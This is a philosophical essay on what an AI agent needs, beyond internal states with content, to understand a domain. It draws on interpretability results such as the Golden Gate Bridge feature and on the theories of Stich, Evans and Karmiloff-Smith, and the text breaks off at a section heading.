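# What an artificial agent needs, beyond internal states with content, to understand a domain

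## What does it mean for a mechanism to have content, and what is left to ask?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about an environment and acts on it. Many such agents now use a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, as their core. Researchers can find parts of these networks whose activity stands for particular things, such as a bridge, a disease or an error in code. Philosophers say that such a part has *content*, meaning that it is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it.

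An agent may have internal states with content about bridges or diseases and still not understand those subjects. A hospital chart, for example, has content about a patient's blood pressure but does not understand hypertension. *Mechanism-level content* is content that a part of a system carries and some process in the system uses, whether or not the rest of the system can use it. *Agent-level understanding* is the whole system's understanding of a *domain*, which is a subject matter with its elements and the dependencies among them. The philosophical problem is what must be added to mechanism-level content to get agent-level understanding.

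### How a network stores and processes information

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function to it and passes the result on. Every connection has a *weight*, which sets how much one neuron affects the next. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. The programmers feed it old credit cases and score its outputs against the ratings human assessors gave. After each round, the program changes its weights slightly to lower the error, and it eventually rates credit. The same starting program, trained on different data, could have ended up guessing people's political affiliation.

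A network therefore holds information in two places. Its weights hold information from training and normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Its *activations*, the numbers its neurons output for a given input, change with the input.

Language models work the same way. The model converts each word or piece of a word (a "token") into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads from this running list and adds to it; the list is called the *residual stream*. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

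Single neurons are a poor place to look for content, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis is that networks represent properties as *directions*. We can treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. One direction in that space might correspond to furriness, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry. Such a direction is called a *feature*. A high-dimensional space has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a network can hold more features than it has neurons, although the features interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat it as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

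A *circuit* is a set of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure. One well-studied circuit is in a small network that learned clock-style addition, where the count starts again after a fixed number. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, recount how Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it and found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

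A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the network's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cautions that the implications of a successful probe are less obvious than people tend to assume.

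### Three conditions for content

The oldest idea is that a state is about whatever it covaries with. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this exact with mutual information. For an internal state *R* and a thing *z* that it might represent,

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where *H(R)* is the average surprise in learning the value of *R*, and *H(R | z)* is the surprise that remains once one knows *z*. If the two are unrelated the difference is zero. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense.

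Covariation alone is not enough to give a mechanism content. It is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and nearly everything correlates with something. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock, but nobody would say that it represents the ink.

Teleosemantics, a family of theories associated with Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, adds a condition about the state's history. A state represents *z* if it has the *function* of tracking *z*, and it has that function because evolution or learning kept it for doing so. The state therefore misrepresents when something other than *z* triggers it. Correlation alone cannot account for such errors, because a correlation can only be weaker or stronger.

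Functional-role theories instead require that the system use the state, which means the state must help cause the system's behaviour because of the information it carries. Navigating by the map of Toronto meets this requirement, but soaking up spilled milk with it does not. Yetman requires that using the information enable *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in the circumstances. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes similar criteria of information and use and adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Yetman omits that criterion on the ground that content alone explains neither success nor failure. For example, a driver with an accurate map will still reliably get lost if they hold the compass backwards.

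Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether to tie representation to a particular task, as Harding does. Yetman thinks this is too narrow, because having a map of Toronto should explain how a person gets from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, not only how they got from the station to the shopping centre.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for content in a language model dates from May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that the AI company Anthropic had released that March. Their instrument was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few ingredients from a very large stock:

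$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the vector of activations at the model's middle layer, each *dᵢ* is a feature direction, *fᵢ(x)* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and feature activity, and the second penalty pushes most of the *fᵢ* to zero. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65 per cent never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One of the features that did fire responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

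To check covariation, Templeton and colleagues tested the feature's *specificity*, meaning whether the text really refers to the bridge when the feature is active. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored consistently well, and the very strongest were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

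The converse test is for *sensitivity*, or whether the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. The evidence for this is thin, and Templeton and colleagues say they found it hard to measure. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and each time this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to labelling the feature with the bridge's name, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had said that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is reasonable as engineering, but for a theory of content it leaves some doubt about whether the state is about the bridge or about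 a looser class of famous sights in which the bridge is the central case.

Testing the functional-role condition requires an intervention. In *steering*, researchers hold a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model ordinarily answered that it was an AI and had none, but when steered it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The public could talk to a steered version for a while, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its answers kept turning to the bridge.

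This is good evidence that the direction causally affects outputs, and that its effects concern the right subject. It is weaker evidence that the model *relies* on the feature to answer bridge questions correctly, because the model never reaches ten times the feature's maximum activation on its own. Another feature from the same study provides better evidence of reliance. It fires on the names of program functions that add numbers, even on a function that only calls another one that adds. It was among the ten features that contributed most when the model worked through such code. When the researchers forced it on during a multiplication of 1 and 2, the model gave the result as 3.

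No experiment directly settles whether the feature meets the teleosemantic condition. Beckmann and Queloz report Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training is itself a form of selection and can give internal states functions. But it is hard to say what training selected *for*. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the first phase of training rewards statistically probable words, whether or not they make a sensible answer. The feature's function might then be to predict the sort of words that follow a mention of the bridge. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises the same worry by requiring functions directed at particular things in the world. One reply is that later fine-tuning, in which human raters prefer some answers to others, does select for answers that are sensible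 and true. Claude 3 Sonnet had been fine-tuned, but that does not establish whether fine-tuning affected this feature in particular.

Research has since moved from single features to the connections between them. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The researchers traced the links between features and found that those for her symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that the preeclampsia feature activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis. This experiment comes closer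 to meeting the requirements of functional-role theories than the bridge experiment did, because the intervention removed something the model was using to reach a right answer.

Later work has also complicated the picture. Researchers use "the preeclampsia feature" as a label for several related features. Conversely, in a 2026 study, Feucht and colleagues found a single group of 28 neurons in the model Llama-3.1-8B that handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. Beckmann and Queloz criticise sparse autoencoders, listing features that fail to generalise, features that split or absorb one another, and some that may be statistical artefacts.

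### Two greenhouses

Suppose these problems are solved for a simple case. An agent runs a commercial greenhouse using sensor readings, the weather forecast and a log of when the valves opened. One of its internal states rises and falls with the moisture of the soil, and training preserved the state because it tracked moisture in this way. If an engineer suppresses the state, a number comes out wrong. When a sensor corrodes, the state misrepresents the moisture.

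In the *display-only* greenhouse, only one process reads this state, and it draws a figure on a screen. Watering runs on a timer. The memory stores dates and temperatures. When a bed of seedlings dies, the module that writes the incident report picks a likely-sounding cause from a list.

The *connected* greenhouse has the same, equally accurate state, but its planner also uses that state to decide whether to water before a hot afternoon. Its memory stores the state alongside what happened to the plants. When a bed of tomatoes fails, the system uses the stored values to explain that the soil stayed wet for nine days and the roots rotted.

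The theories of content treat the states in the two greenhouses alike. Their covariation and training history are the same by stipulation. The state in the display-only greenhouse also has a use, since it robustly explains why the screen shows the right figure in all weathers. It meets Harding's criteria when the task is to display moisture. Yetman's remark about getting from anywhere to anywhere somewhat favours the connected greenhouse, but none of his four conditions requires the connection.

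Still, it is natural to say that the connected agent has some grasp of soil moisture and that the display-only agent has only a gauge. The difference seems to be that the connected agent combines the moisture value with what it has stored about heat, roots and last month's losses, and uses the combination to change what it does about them. The number of readers doesn't explain the difference, because wiring the state to forty screens instead of one would add readers but no understanding. Results over one season don't explain it either, because with a well-set timer and a mild summer, the display-only greenhouse might grow equally good tomatoes. Making this account of the difference precise, and finding out whether it is enough, is much harder than describing the example.

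This question is easy to confuse with two others. One is whether the states of AI systems have content at all. Sceptics hold that a system trained on text merely shuffles symbols whose meaning comes from its human readers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) replies that findings about the models' internal workings satisfy the main philosophical requirements on representation. But even defenders of content limit what they claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models have states grounded in the world, but consider it improbable that such states suffice for understanding. Yetman stays neutral on understanding, and Harding confines the claim about content to components of systems. The greenhouse puzzle arises after we grant that the states have content.

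The other question is whether the system is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that system. The descriptions of the two greenhouses differ only in which processes read which state, and neither mentions experience. Some philosophers hold that nothing can understand without being conscious, which is a possible answer to the puzzle but needs a separate argument.

### Is anything left to ask?

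A deflationist will say that nothing is left to explain, because we already know which processes read the moisture state in each greenhouse. On this view, we can also describe a language model completely by saying that it turns text into vectors, passes them through layers of arithmetic and returns probabilities. Others, whom Queloz and Beckmann call "indifferentists", do not care either way so long as the outputs are good.

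Queloz and Beckmann answer both from the position of someone who has to rely on the system. A doctor with a perplexing case consults a model, which proposes an unusual diagnosis, and she has to decide whether to believe it. The mathematical description does not help, because it is equally true of a model that is right and of one that is producing nonsense. A score of 95 per cent on a benchmark of medical diagnosis helps a little, but a model can reach that score through shortcuts that break down on unusual cases like hers. To check how the model did on similar patients, she would need to know which patients count as similar, and that depends on the cause of the disease, which she is still trying to find out.

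So she has to ask whether the process that produced the answer depends on what makes a difference to the disease, whether it would hold up if the case were slightly different, and whether it fits with the model's answers about treatment. According to Queloz and Beckmann, anyone who asks this has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

The argument seems right against indifference, at least where checking the answer independently is slow or expensive, but it proves somewhat less against deflationism. A deflationist can agree that some pattern-matching tracks the structure of a domain and deserves trust while other pattern-matching does not, and still decline to call the first kind "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann would say that this concedes the debate, since the distinction now serves every purpose the word did, and they may be right. But showing that users need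 the distinction does not show that any existing system's pattern-matching is of the first kind, or which facts about a system would make it so.

A grower about to leave for two weeks with a heatwave forecast needs those facts. The figure on the screen is correct in both greenhouses, but she has to find out whether it would affect the watering.

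## When does content belong to the whole agent and not just to a part?

The puzzle of the two greenhouses has an older version about people. A person's visual system uses small differences between the images on her two retinas to work out how far away things are. Its measurements have content, but she has no beliefs about her retinal images and may never have heard of a retina. From the late 1960s, philosophers and psychologists tried to explain how states like these differ from beliefs.

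### Persons and their parts

Daniel Dennett drew the first distinction in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*. If a woman snatches her hand off a stove, we can say she did it because it hurt and she wanted the pain to stop. This is a *personal* explanation, because it is about her. We can also describe the nerves that carried the signal and the muscles that contracted, which is a *subpersonal* explanation, because it is about parts of her. Hornsby (2000) recounts in *Personal and Sub-Personal* that Dennett thought mental things belong only in non-mechanistic explanations. On this view it makes no sense to identify a pain or a belief with a state of the brain.

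The subpersonal level soon came to include more than nerves. Psychologists who modelled the mind as a computer wrote of the visual system *calculating* a distance, and so attributed content to parts of a person. Drayson's *The fragmented mind* quotes Dennett saying in 1978 that such theories divide a person into subsystems and explain what she does by how the subsystems interact. By then some critics had objected that only a whole person can represent or calculate anything. Others feared a regress, in which a thinking person contains smaller thinkers, who contain smaller ones still. Drayson reports that many philosophers have since reconsidered, partly because these theories have done so well in psychology and partly because the regress may end. Dennett himself gave up the idea that personal explanation is truly independent, but Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* defends it against him.

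We can explain the same ability by attributing content to the whole agent or to its parts. In Drayson's example, a pianist can play "Moon River" but cannot describe what her hands do. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson would say that the pianist herself knows a proposition, that this is the way to play the song. Jerry Fodor would instead attribute the instructions for playing it to parts of an information-processing system, as we might with a computer that does sums.

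Dennett's distinction therefore separates two kinds of attribution but doesn't specify when the personal kind is correct. We rarely need a criterion for people, because nobody doubts that there is a person who has beliefs. But we start with the parts of an artificial agent and want to know whether any content belongs to the whole.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, proposed two tests for distinguishing beliefs from what he called *subdoxastic* states, which help to cause a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

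One of his examples is grammar. After hearing a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, speakers with no training can sort new ones very consistently, but they cannot say how they do it. Some mechanism leads from the sound of the sentence to the judgement, and it plausibly uses stored information about the language. Stich assumes for the sake of argument that the mechanism stores rules, although he doubts that it does. An ordinary speaker has one of these rules, *r*, in her language system, while a linguist who has worked *r* out also believes it.

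Stich's first test is *access to consciousness*. If a normal, cooperative adult believes something and we ask her about it, she will usually say so, and even if she keeps quiet she becomes aware of it. Speakers have no such access to their rules of grammar, and Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much less work if they did.

The second test is *inferential integration*. Almost any belief can help a person reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich therefore calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". Subdoxastic states lead only to a narrow range of conclusions.

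He shows this with a case about the linguist Noam Chomsky. Suppose your language system stores the rule *r*, and you come to believe that if *r* is true, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that he is mistaken, because you cannot use the stored rule together with your new belief in reasoning. If you *believed* *r*, even wrongly, you probably would draw the conclusion. The content is the same in both cases, but only the belief can combine with whatever else you think.

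Beliefs are also easier to acquire than states of the visual system. You could come to believe that a dot is slightly displaced on your left retina because a trustworthy person told you or because you read it off an instrument, but probably no belief of yours could put your visual system into the state that represents that displacement.

The two tests can give different results. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the retouched one more attractive but could not say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so the information was not completely inaccessible, and Stich admits that the intuition against calling it a belief is weakest here. He relies on integration to settle the case. A man who also believed that the earlobes in the retouched photograph were enlarged would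 be unlikely to infer that several features were enlarged, unless he first became aware of the pupils.

Stich suspected that access and integration go together in people for some underlying reason, though he did not know what it was. A machine can easily have one without the other. The display-only greenhouse shows the soil moisture on a screen but cannot use the figure to decide anything. If reporting were enough for content to belong to the whole agent, the greenhouse's moisture reading would qualify.

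### Harman's objection

In his 1973 book *Thought*, Gilbert Harman gave an argument that seems to remove the boundary between content that belongs to the whole agent and content that belongs only to a part. Harman held that perception is a kind of inference, in which a perceiver works out where objects are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that this inference starts with the stimulation of the retina. The perceiver uses these stimulations as people use beliefs in inference, so there is some reason to say that he believes them. By the same reasoning, the display-only greenhouse believes that its soil is wet, because its display process derives a figure from the moisture state.

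Stich accepts that perception may well involve inference, and he thinks experiments should decide whether it resembles ordinary reasoning closely enough to count as inference. But he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. Even if we called all the states involved "beliefs", he argues, the ones that people can report and reason with freely would still differ from the others, and psychologists would need a new word for them.

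Stich adds that Harman cannot tell us *what* the perceiver believes. Harman concedes that a typical perceiver knows nothing about his retinal nerve, so he suggests that the stimulations have a content we cannot easily put into words. Stich thinks the content is easy to put into words, and that the difficulty arises only if we insist that the perceiver believes it.

This reply seems right, and it is useful here because it doesn't depend on the word "belief". Whatever we call the moisture state, the two greenhouses differ in what that state can combine with.

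### Thoughts that recombine

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), approached the boundary through the structure of thoughts. His *generality constraint* is a condition on having thoughts at all. Write *T(Fa)* for "the agent can think that *a* is *F*". Then

$$T(Fa) \wedge T(Gb) \;\Rightarrow\; T(Ga) \wedge T(Fb)$$

Someone who can think that the tomatoes are wet and that the peppers are dry can also think that the tomatoes are dry and that the peppers are wet. She need not believe these things or have any reason to consider them, but her concepts must not prevent her from thinking them.

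*La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico* (Skidelsky, 2007) explains Evans's view that thinking that *a* is *F* takes two abilities, one for thinking about *a* and one for thinking of things as *F*. The agent can also use each ability in other thoughts, so the thought that *a* is *F* belongs to two series: *Fa*, *Fb*, *Fc* and so on, and *Fa*, *Ga*, *Ha* and so on. An agent with abilities for 20 objects and 30 properties, 50 abilities in all, can think 600 such thoughts. On this view, having a concept is having an ability of this kind.

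Martin Davies used Evans's idea in 1989 to give Stich's distinction a firmer basis. In his view the basic difference is *conceptualisation*. A person can believe something only if she has the concepts that make up its content, but she can be in a subdoxastic state without having the concepts that make up that state's content. He thought this explains Stich's two tests. A content is accessible in the relevant sense if the person can think thoughts with that content, which requires concepts, and beliefs combine with one another because they have concepts in common.

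A visual system might happen to represent every combination of the things it deals with. Davies replies that this would be a fact about that system, whereas satisfying the constraint is part of what it is to have a thought. He also points out that, taken together, a person's thoughts and her subdoxastic states do not satisfy the constraint. For example, a child can think that the cat is asleep, and her visual system can represent an edge as having a certain retinal disparity. But she cannot think about the cat's retinal disparity, because she lacks the concept of retinal disparity, and her visual system cannot represent the edge as asleep.

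### Why the line is not sharp

Skidelsky argues that none of these criteria separates beliefs from subdoxastic states in a principled way. One problem with the consciousness criterion is that we seem to attribute unconscious beliefs to one another quite often. Davies also noted that people reason from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q* without being able to state the general rule they follow, and that rule hardly seems subdoxastic. Skidelsky finds some of Davies's arguments weak but agrees that access to consciousness is not enough by itself to distinguish the two kinds of state.

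She argues against integration using examples from Mark Richard. In one, a man believes that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and also believes that Clemens is asleep. If he doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, he will not expect trouble. Both states are beliefs, but they fail to combine because he represents the same person in two ways. A subdoxastic state may likewise fail to combine with beliefs merely because it is in a different format.

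Richard also argues that subdoxastic states are promiscuous after all, if we treat inference as any causal path from one state to another. The visual system's state causes a belief about distance, and that belief can lead to almost anything, so the visual state can too. This second argument is less convincing, because all of those paths run through the one belief and would disappear without it. By the same standard, the display-only greenhouse would count as integrated whenever a grower reads the screen and acts on it, even though the grower would be doing the reasoning.

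Conceptualisation has a different problem, which is that a lack of concepts is not enough to make a state subdoxastic. Many philosophers, including Davies, think that perceptual experience has content that does not require concepts. For example, we can see more shades of colour than we have concepts for. But seeing a shade is something a person does, and we would not class it with the early processing of retinal images.

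People's beliefs are also less unified than the contrast suggests. Drayson cites the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis thought his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations and were never all active at once. He failed to combine three beliefs about his own neighbourhood, so we cannot demand perfect integration from a machine.

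Skidelsky's own proposal is to return to the personal and subpersonal levels, sorting states by whether they belong to the person or to a subsystem and by the kind of explanation in which they appear. This may serve psychology well, but it helps less with an artificial agent, because whether a state belongs to the whole is what we want to find out. Stich's criterion helps more, even though it is vague. He himself wrote that subdoxastic states are *largely* isolated, and a distinction with many borderline cases can still have clear cases on each side.

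### From knowledge in the system to knowledge to the system

The philosophers above took the boundary between a part's content and the whole agent's content as fixed and asked where it lies. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied how knowledge crosses it. Her *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) hypothesises a process, *representational redescription*, by which information *in* a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge *to* that system.

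Her 1986 account has four levels, which later writers often reduce to three. At level I (for "implicit"), a child has a procedure that works but can only run it as a whole. At level E1, the procedure's parts have become explicit, so other processes can operate on them. At the highest level, E+, the child can also become conscious of the parts and talk about them.

One of her studies, recounted in *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021), was about how French children learn articles. In French, *un mouchoir* can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children first use the article correctly. Later, some begin to say *un de mouchoir* when they mean "one handkerchief", which is wrong but keeps the two meanings apart. Later still, they drop the *de* and sound as they did at the start.

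Karmiloff-Smith thought the children's early and late speech rested on qualitatively different representations, because the older children could also track what they were referring to across a whole conversation. She held that success drives the change, since the children had already mastered the article when they began to make the new mistakes.

An examiner who heard only *un mouchoir* could not tell a younger child from an older one. This matters for machines as well, because two systems could give the same right answers while only one of them could use what it knows for anything else.

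A second task shows the parts of a procedure becoming available. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw "a man that does not exist". Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, retells the findings through an invented child called Paloma. At first Paloma can draw only an ordinary man. Later she leaves out his left leg, and later still she swaps an arm and a leg. In several domains that Karmiloff-Smith studied, children were at level I at age three or four, E1 at five and E+ at six or seven.

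Abrahamsen suggests that Paloma may instead gain a process that uses her existing concept of a leg to find where the leg gets drawn in her drawing procedure, without building a new representation of that procedure. A further process then lets her rearrange the parts. Abrahamsen prefers this explanation because it is simpler to add ways of using old representations than to add new ones. But she admits that such general processes ought to help in every domain at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that each domain developed separately. At the time, no working model supported either account.

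If Abrahamsen is right, a network might have one representation and several processes that can each access part of it. An engineer who looks inside the network for a second, more explicit copy of the same information may therefore be looking for the wrong thing.

### Could a network redescribe its own knowledge?

At a conference in Oxford in 1987, McClelland presented a small neural network that had learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it first used the number of weights and only later their distance from the centre. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had perhaps explained the implicit part of children's knowledge but not the more important part, redescription.

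She and the philosopher Andy Clark made this a general claim in 1993, in "The Cognizer's Innards". They argued that what a *connectionist* network learns, meaning the kind of neural network psychologists then used as a model of the mind, stays implicit in how the network works. People go on to redescribe what they have learned, but the network stops there because many pieces of its knowledge share the same connections. This sharing helps it to generalise but makes it practically impossible to take out one piece and work on it separately.

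Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, agrees about the networks and compares them to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good evolutionary reason for this, but the cuckoo has no idea what it is. Dennett asks what we would have to add to the cuckoo for it to appreciate the reason. The popular answer is symbols, because a system can move them around and build larger structures out of them. He thinks this answer is bound to be right in some sense but explains little, since we still need to know how a network could come to have symbols.

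Dennett suggests that concepts come from language. A child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and gets into the habit of repeating it near the stove, without much idea of what it means. The words become familiar objects in her memory, with their own associations, and she can later recall and examine them when there is no stove in sight. In time she can do without the sounds, and the labels that remain are concepts. A polar bear deals with snow far more skilfully than a lion would, but in his view it cannot think about snow in general, because it has no language with which to separate the concept from its skills.

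Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that this reversed cause and effect. In their view, people have language because they can already redescribe what they know, and some animals without language may be able to do so too. Dennett called his own account speculative and allowed that people might have inborn tendencies towards internal labelling. The disagreement bears on language models because they begin with words. If Dennett is right, they start with the raw material that a cuckoo lacks. But he also describes a stage at which the child only mouths her labels, so having the words doesn't show that a system has passed that stage.

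Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also suggested that a network might redescribe itself through skeletonisation, an engineering technique that removes the least relevant units from a trained network. A system could keep the original for everyday use and skeletonise a copy, which would be easier to manipulate. Abrahamsen doubts that this would work, because trimming a network that carries out several steps in one pass need not recover the separate steps. She also thinks that children reuse smaller pieces of knowledge than a whole network. When she and a colleague asked six-year-olds to use dolls to show a *mother*, most chose a woman and a child. For a *grandmother*, many chose a grey-haired woman and a child. They seem to have copied the meaning of *mother* and made the person older.

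McClelland returned to the question in 2021 and accepted that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He described work by his former student Andrew Lampinen that comes closer to this. In Lampinen's system, a third network translates a pattern of activation into the connection strengths of a second network. The pattern then serves as a description of the second network's knowledge, and a network can transform it like any other pattern. Lampinen trained a system to turn patterns for winning certain games into patterns for losing them. The system could then do the same for games on which it had not been trained to make this change.

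This is an advance on the balance-scale network, since one process now operates on knowledge stored in another. But McClelland points out that Lampinen set up the redescription himself, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children do it on their own. Similarly, the sparse autoencoders that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature make knowledge hidden in a network explicit to the researchers, not to the network.

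### Questions for a present-day network

Suppose a language model has a feature for preeclampsia, as in the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, and we want to know whether the knowledge belongs to the whole model or only to that part.

To apply Dennett's distinction, we ask whether anything the model does has to be explained by what *the model* takes to be true. In his 1969 version, the distinction is a difference in kind. We can't answer this question with a single experiment, so we have to rely on the other criteria for evidence.

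Access to consciousness can mean conscious experience or reporting. In the first sense, the difference is again one of kind, and the model's reports do not settle whether it has any conscious experience. In the second sense, researchers can test whether the active feature causes the model to report that it suspects preeclampsia, by suppressing the feature and seeing whether the report changes. This kind of access is a matter of degree, because a report can be more or less reliable and can need more or less prompting. Whether a model understands anything by keeping track of its own states is a separate question.

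To meet the generality constraint, the model must be able to represent every combination of the conditions and patients that it can represent at all. Evans meant this as a difference of kind, so the model fails if its concepts put even one combination permanently out of reach. A test can only sample the combinations and give a percentage. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model has reusable abilities or has learned each combination separately. To find out, we would need to look at the mechanism.

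The test for redescription is whether other processes in the model can change one step of a diagnostic procedure and leave the rest alone. Redescription comes in levels, so this is mostly a question of degree, although Karmiloff-Smith believed that the underlying representations differ in kind. We should also ask whether the model or an engineer did the redescribing.

Inferential integration is a matter of degree, and it is the easiest to test. We can tell the model a new fact, for example that patients with preeclampsia now go to ward 6, then describe a woman's symptoms without naming the condition and ask where she should go. If the model sends her to ward 6, we can try other new facts, about drugs, staffing or insurance, and see how many it can combine with the feature's content. If it gets the ward right only when someone types the word "preeclampsia", the feature is much like the rule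 of grammar that never combined with your belief about Chomsky.

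## What do theories of understanding say must be added?

A model that sends the right patients to ward 6 does well on Stich's test of integration, but it may not understand preeclampsia. A trainee nurse can believe every sentence in a textbook chapter on preeclampsia, and draw conclusions from them, with little idea why the disease does what it does. In the late twentieth century, philosophers took a new interest in what someone like her is missing. Most of them were writing about people and assumed that understanding belongs to the whole person. Their theories therefore suggest what an artificial agent might need beyond content that the whole system can use.

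### Knowing the facts without grasping them

What the nurse lacks is usually called *grasping*. Roughly, knowing a fact means accepting a truth on good grounds, and grasping a subject also requires appreciating how its parts bear on one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Bradford Skow. A person can know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red, because she has no idea how acid turns the paper red.

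Telling her how might not be enough, because she could learn that explanation by heart too. Alison Hills makes a similar point about morality. Someone can accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity *because* we owe help to the very needy, with only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. The explanation is then just one more fact that they accept. For this reason, many philosophers hold that a person could know every fact about a subject, including what explains what, and still not understand it.

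Stephen Grimm objects to the litmus example. He argues that if understanding always required knowing the mechanism, we would have very little of it. Most people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, but few could describe the chemistry. Others say that people in such cases have some understanding, but not much. Ordinary speakers do seem to set a higher standard for understanding than for knowing. Wilkenfeld et al. found that people require a deeper explanation before saying that someone "understands why" something happened than before saying that she "knows why". They connect this with our interest in finding useful experts to consult.

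Grasping something is different from feeling that you understand it. The philosopher Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding, because a bad explanation can satisfy people too. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong. Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. So we need to say what grasping is without appealing to the feeling.

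### Seeing how things hang together

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it, and Wayne Riggs has a similar view. Both describe these connections in terms of *coherence*, a relation among the things a person believes.

In Kvanvig's best-known example, a woman reads a history book full of errors about the Comanche, but by chance her dyslexia makes her misread every error as a truth. She does not know these things, because she got them right by luck. Kvanvig thinks she still understands the subject, because her beliefs are true and fit together. Grimm and Duncan Pritchard find it implausible that anyone could come to understand something by luck alone.

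A more serious objection is that coherent beliefs are easy to come by, and conspiracy theorists often have them. Kvanvig can exclude conspiracy theorists by requiring the beliefs to be true, but then it's unclear why coherence should matter so much. Jaegwon Kim distinguished two things a person might grasp when she understands why a metal bar rusted. One is that a sentence about the rust follows from sentences about the damp air, the metal and a law of nature. The other is that the rust itself depends on the damp air. Only this dependence is a relation in the world, and it seems to be what we want to understand.

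Grimm takes this second view. He thinks we understand *dependence relations*, of which causation is one kind, and he compares a person's representation of them to a map that can move. Suppose the map has places for watering, drainage, soil moisture and root rot. Each place can take different values, and arrows run from watering and drainage to moisture, and from moisture to rot. Someone who has grasped the map can change the value for drainage and work out that moisture and rot would change while watering stayed the same. Understanding requires this ability, not just accepting that the map is accurate.

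Catherine Elgin also stresses that people who see the connections can apply their understanding to new cases, as a mechanic does when she works out how an unfamiliar engine runs. But Elgin does not think everything we use in understanding has to be true. A paint sample can show us what jonquil yellow looks like even if its own shade is slightly off, and she thinks the simplified laws of science work similarly. Her critics reply that when a simplification helps, it helps because of what it gets right.

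All of these accounts still use "seeing" connections as a metaphor. When Grimm and Elgin explain it, they describe what a person can anticipate or infer.

### What if things had been different?

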